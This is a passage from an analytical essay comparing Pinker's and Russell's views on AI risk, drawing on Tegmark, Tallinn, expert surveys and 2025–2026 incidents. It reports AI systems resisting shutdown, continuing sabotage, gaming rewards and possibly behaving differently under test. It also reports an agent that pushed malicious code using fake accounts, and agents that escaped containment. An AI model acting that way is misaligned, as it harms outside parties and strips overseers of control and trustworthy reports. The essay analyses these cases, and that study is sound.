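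The other reason is that the reward has to come from people, who are bad at specifying it. An agent rewarded for points in a racing game found a loophole that gave it endless points without winning the race. A vacuuming robot rewarded for the dust it sucks up can dump the dust and suck it up again. Dragan's answer, which is close to Russell's, is that the robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what people want and ask when it is unsure. She points out that a robot that takes the reward literally may resist correction, since correction would lower its score.

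Dragan also asks whose wishes should count. A self-driving car has passengers and a designer, and it shares the road with pedestrians. She says AI research can supply ways of combining these people's values but can't determine which one to use. Her case is easier to defend than Russell's because it is narrower and concerns failures that engineers can already observe.

### Tegmark on competence and planning

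In *Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete*, Tegmark argues that "the real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence." People who build a hydroelectric dam flood anthills without hating ants, and Tegmark doesn't want humanity to be in the ants' position. He regards intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals, good or bad, and observes that a more intelligent Hitler would not have made things better. He doesn't think obedience is enough either, and writes that a superintelligence that perfectly served its owner would be like the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann "on steroids".

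Tegmark says that a superintelligence is by definition better at achieving its goals than people are at achieving theirs, and "will therefore prevail." That doesn't follow from the definition, because the result of a conflict also depends on what each side starts with. A chess grandmaster without most of his pieces can lose to an amateur. But Tegmark does give reasons to expect people to hand their advantages over to machines. Replacing workers with cheaper machines is profitable, scientists are curious, and nearly everyone wants the medical advances that AI could bring. These incentives would remain even if acting on them left people with no work that machines couldn't do better.

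Tegmark therefore argues that researchers must learn to make AI "understand, adopt, and retain our goals" before AGI arrives. These are separate tasks, since a machine could understand what people want without pursuing it. He rejects the charge of scaremongering and calls this work safety engineering. Before the moon landing, NASA worked through everything that could go wrong when it put astronauts on top of a 110-metre rocket full of fuel and sent them where nobody could help. NASA's task was easier because it had a particular rocket to analyse, whereas nobody has built AGI, but the comparison does show that people can list a project's dangers without opposing it. Tegmark is enthusiastic about AGI, which he thinks could help to cure diseases and spread life through the cosmos. He also thinks people will work harder towards such a future if they picture it in detail.

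### Tallinn's dissident message

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, and *Dissident Messages* compares the warning about AI with the dissidents' demand that the occupation end. A few people stated that demand openly and suffered greatly for it, more cautious people repeated it in diluted form, and Estonia regained its independence in 1991. Tallinn first discussed the AI warning in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, and then failed to interest his colleagues at Skype. He warns that continued progress in AI could set off "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone." He thought the warning had reached the equivalent of 1988, when people could raise the subject but still hedged. The comparison explains how a true message can spread, but it can't show that the AI warning is true, because false prophecies have also begun with a few determined people.

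Tallinn bases his warning on what he calls the "human-brain regime". For a hundred thousand years, human brains have done more than anything else on Earth to shape the future, and superhuman AI would end that. Tallinn compares this to what happened to evolution, which produced a species that plans better than evolution does and now decides its own future. Evolution had no foresight and never tried to keep control, so its failure is weak evidence about whether people would fail. Tallinn accepts that people are smarter than evolution, but asks whether they are smart enough to avoid the same outcome.

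Tallinn's most distinctive claim is that superintelligence is an environmental risk. People die within minutes without air that is near room temperature, at a pressure of about 100 kilopascals and rich enough in oxygen, but computers don't need such air. A superintelligence that cared mainly about efficient computation might make the planet much colder, killing people without ever fighting them. This is Russell's oxygen example on a larger scale. Tallinn explains why the machine needn't be hostile, but he assumes that a machine could gain the power to remake the planet. He thinks that debates about unemployment and biased algorithms miss both this danger and most of the benefits, since nearly all the resources that civilisation could use are in space.

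### Is there a bomb on the plane?

Tallinn cites, as evidence that the message is spreading, a survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers called the risks from highly advanced AI an important problem or one of the most important in the field. He asks readers to imagine being on a plane about to take off and hearing that 40 percent of the experts believe there is a bomb on board.

The number is right. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They received 352 replies, from 21 percent of those contacted. The survey included an excerpt from Russell's argument and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. Thirty-four percent said it did, and another 5 percent said the problem was among the most important in the field, for a total of 39 percent.

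The comparison with a bomb is misleading, though. People can think a problem is important without expecting disaster, and 63 percent of respondents thought this problem less valuable to work on at the time than others in the field. Tallinn could have made a better argument from the same survey. Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of a bomb.

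Tallinn also wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if a new survey found a majority calling AI safety important. Concern has grown. In 2023, 41 percent of respondents called Russell's version of the alignment problem a "very important problem", according to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on LessWrong. This was the second-highest option, and a larger share chose it than chose the top two combined in 2016. The median estimate of extinction risk has moved much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer to one version of the question was still 5 percent, while the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, with results still to come.

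These numbers depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent when the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a similar question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed a doomer's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Perhaps studying the arguments persuades people, or perhaps worried people are more likely to study them. The surveys show that many researchers don't consider the fear absurd, but they can't show that it is correct.

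Selinger's complaint about Tallinn was different: he said Tallinn offers no realistic steps, and the essay supports this criticism. Tallinn welcomes safety papers from AI companies and references to the subject by governments and international bodies, then hopes for leaders who can "rise above the usual tribal, zero-sum games", without explaining how.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Tallinn co-founded, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This demand is much more definite than Tegmark's position in 2019, when he wanted safety research to finish before AGI arrived. Under the ban, superintelligence would have to wait for the research, however long that took. The statement doesn't specify who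 would enforce the ban, so Selinger's complaint still has some force.

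## Where the two sides part, and what has happened since

Pinker and Russell both think that intelligence consists of processing information, and that how well a system can reach its goals is separate from what those goals are. They confirmed this in June 2020 on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker cited the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason can't determine its own goals. Russell had made the same point in the book with a chessboard. Nobody can work out from the board and pieces that the aim is checkmate, because the same set can be used for suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces.

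Pinker added the qualification that people who depend on how others treat them can't get away with insisting that only their own interests count, so arguing with one another pushes them towards impartiality. That gives some hope about machines that need people's cooperation, but none about machines that don't.

Their disagreement comes down to four questions.

### Can a machine resist people without wanting power?

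Pinker holds that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, so an engineered machine would have no reason to share it. Russell accepts this. In 2020 he said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who blamed a will to dominance, and he called the idea a straw man. He worries instead about instrumental goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. In the book, he compares relying on an off switch to saying that people can avoid losing to the chess computer Deep Blue by just making the right moves.

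Pinker called it fallacious to argue that an AI would try to preserve itself. He wrote that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down, and that a bee dies for the sake of its colony when it stings someone. He added that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused orders when its battery ran low.

The iPhone is a poor example because it doesn't plan. The bee plans a little, but it supports Russell's argument more than Pinker's. It dies because its death serves the colony, and by the same logic a machine would accept shutdown when that served its objective and resist when it didn't. Pinker refutes the argument as he describes it, in which a system must preserve itself "at all costs", but Russell needs only the weaker claim that staying on is usually useful. Pinker's remark about customers is a better reply, since people decide which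 machines to build and buy. They can get rid of the ones that resist, but only if they notice the resistance.

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some AI models had interfered with attempts to shut them down, possibly because they put an instruction to finish a task ahead of a conflicting one. Even this innocent explanation is close to what Russell predicted, because he never supposed that a machine would need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. It also helps Pinker's case, since clearer instructions might solve the problem.

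Tests of a related danger have been more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers varied the scenarios, including whether the model faced replacement, and found no sabotage by any of the four models. UK AISI later tested two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and again found that neither started sabotage unprompted. However, when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at about twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6. The institute also couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

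A better test would give a model a long task and then, halfway through, clearly order it to stop, in a setting it couldn't tell from real work. If highly capable models stopped every time, ordinary training would seem enough to overcome the incentive Russell describes. If models resisted more as they got better at planning, Pinker's point about evolution would be irrelevant, even though it is true.

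### Would it do what people meant?

Pinker thinks a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers meant and balance their conflicting goals. In 2020 he pointed out that engineers design even stupid artefacts to meet more than one goal. A car gets people from A to B, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He said a machine that relentlessly pursued one goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

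Russell replied that the number of goals is "a complete red herring". Once someone has decided how to trade them off, any list of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and the machine will pursue whichever ranks highest. Anything people left off the list would be at risk, like the oxygen in his example about the oceans. On the podcast he gave the colour of the sky as another example. It doesn't appear on lists of human values because nobody has ever had to defend it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He invited Pinker to write out the correct objective so that others could look for ways it would fail.

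Pinker didn't attempt it. He answered that the frightening stories all involve a single goal, and that nobody would put a system with only one goal in charge of anything. He conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell had an example of that too. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told him that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and release it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing what to show people by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun said Facebook had given that up years earlier because it was the incorrect objective. Facebook did correct the mistake, as Pinker would expect, but by then it had already used that objective worldwide.

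Russell's argument about lists is strongest against a machine that has no information about what people care about beyond the list. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about what people care about, and could probably predict that they like a blue sky. Pinker is therefore right that a machine can understand what people want, but it may or may not act on that understanding.

An incident in July 2026 bears directly on this. UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious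 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were only part of the test. But it also attacked frequently in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so mistakes about the facts may not explain all of its attacks. When the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked no less often. They found similar results in other companies' models.

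This is good evidence against the assumption that a machine will do what people want if it understands what they want. It still falls far short of demonstrating the paper-clip machine. The researchers had asked for hacking and removed the safeguards, and a model's answer to a separate question may not show what influenced it during the task. The result fits what Pinker wrote in 2019 less well than his later view that a single network trained towards a single goal may be stupid about everything else.

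Anthropic's newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models becoming better at recognising a test. In Anthropic's assessment of some separate incidents, its newer models also did much better than Mythos 5, but still took harmful actions at rates that worried the company. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model carried out such attacks more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

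So greater ability hasn't reliably brought better conduct. Pinker's 2019 argument implies it should, without any special effort by developers. To test that, researchers would have to compare models of different ability that had the same safety training, in scenarios the models took to be real.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of than people. Russell replies in the book that if "smarter than humans" is meaningless, then so is "smarter than gorillas", and gorillas would have nothing to fear from humans. On the podcast he gave the example of chimpanzees, which beat people at memorising strings of digits, and asked which species anyone would rather be. Pinker objected that such comparisons assume the cleverer party will compete with the other. That is a fair objection to the conclusion that machines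 will harm people, but the comparison still has meaning, because one species can be more capable overall without being better at everything.

Russell also suggested a way to think about generality. Machines already play the board game Go better than people, but Go is much simpler than real life. The player sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses from a couple of hundred moves for a couple of hundred turns. A person has to control about 600 muscles, make plans that last for years, and learn the rules while much of the situation stays hidden. A system becomes more general if it can keep making very good decisions as researchers remove Go's simplifications one by one. Russell admitted that this is a rough idea rather than a definition, but it gives "smarter than humans" a meaning that people could test.

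In 2020 neither Russell nor Pinker expected the methods of the time to get that far. Russell said that when people proposed to beat human intelligence by making deep learning systems a thousand times bigger, "I just smile." Pinker thought the field had already stalled. He wondered how such a system could cure cancer, when nobody could train it on 60 million other diseases and their cures. Progress since then counts against both predictions, but it weakens Pinker's case more, because he had used the limits of AI as a reason not to worry, while Russell had always said that his concern didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

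The clearest example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It required the abstract, stepwise reasoning that Pinker had said in 2019 was beyond AI, and there were no other instances of the problem to practise on. However, the proof did meet two of the conditions he set for AI's successes, and in these mathematics is more like Go than like running a company or a war. A computer can check exactly whether a proof is correct, and the rules of mathematics don't change while someone is working on it.

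AI also remains uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The questions came in families of four, and the same five models averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across a family. Much of that drop would be expected even if mistakes were random, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time.

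The pattern of mistakes fits Pinker's picture better. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. If intelligence were one quantity, it would be odd for machines that help to settle the Riemann hypothesis to have trouble counting mugs. It makes more sense if seeing and proving theorems are separate abilities, as Pinker thinks. But uneven abilities don't guarantee safety, as the chimpanzees' excellent memory shows.

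Pinker's view that intelligence is a set of separate devices also implies that models' weak areas should improve only when developers work on each of them. The idea of a single scale of intelligence will look much more reasonable if those areas improve together as models get better in general.

### Will people catch the danger in time?

Pinker relies on testing and on institutions that learn from mistakes. Tegmark counts warnings as part of safety engineering, and Russell made a similar point to Pinker in 2020. Nuclear engineers ask what would happen if the molten sodium in a reactor's pipes met the water in its turbines, and Russell thought the safety culture Pinker admires consists of such questions. He said that trying to keep control of AI without ever mentioning how people might lose control reminded him of the party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

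Russell also has less faith in tests. He said that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the circuitry. (The famous Pentium fault was in division, but that doesn't affect his argument.) Trying to prove mathematically that the circuit was correct would have exposed the fault. AI is harder to check than a chip because what matters is the system's effect on the world, and nobody can simulate the whole world first.

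Pinker agreed that engineers should look for ways a system could fail, but he didn't think they should count stories about human extinction among them. If a tiny chance of extinction justifies any amount of effort, he said, people ought to prepare for toxic killer gerbils. He also worried that these stories led clever people to neglect climate change and pandemics, and he said fear had already held back nuclear power, which could have replaced a lot of fossil fuel. Russell answered that nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, and that an accident had ruined the nuclear industry. Pinker's objection works against people who argue from tiny probabilities, which Russell wasn't doing.

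Pinker and Russell made similar forecasts. Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make AI safe or restrict it severely. This is close to Pinker's argument from feedback, but Russell thinks the warnings will help only if people have already discussed what could go wrong.

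In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its AI development for safety reasons for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had decided that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause. Its agents had also recently broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI said Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

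Pinker could call this feedback at work. Engineers noticed a fault, stopped, and made the system safer, and the August pause even followed a rule the company had written in advance. Russell could point out that in September OpenAI tightened the model's containment only after it had got out. Tightening containment after the first failure is fine if that failure is small and somebody sees it. A 35-second stop doesn't help until a person or a monitoring system notices something is wrong, which was Wiener's point in 1960.

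For Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared several of the year's incidents, involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. He said the causes differed, but in none of the cases was anyone monitoring the models properly: "You just don't test without monitoring." This is awkward for Pinker in particular, because he expects people to catch such problems in testing, and here the tests caused them.

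OpenAI has since promised more formal checks. During the September pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It also says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each new level of ability. That weakens Pinker's comparison with the fall in accidental deaths. Engineers could use crashes to make later cars safer because those cars failed in much the same ways as earlier ones.

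Outside scrutiny is growing too, but mostly because companies allow it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company let four research organisations work inside it in November to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

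A public record of incidents would help to decide between Pinker and Russell. It could show whether, as models improve, developers become more or less likely to find dangerous behaviour before it affects anyone outside the developer. But it would reveal little about the models that worry Russell most, which could hide what they were doing from the people keeping the record.
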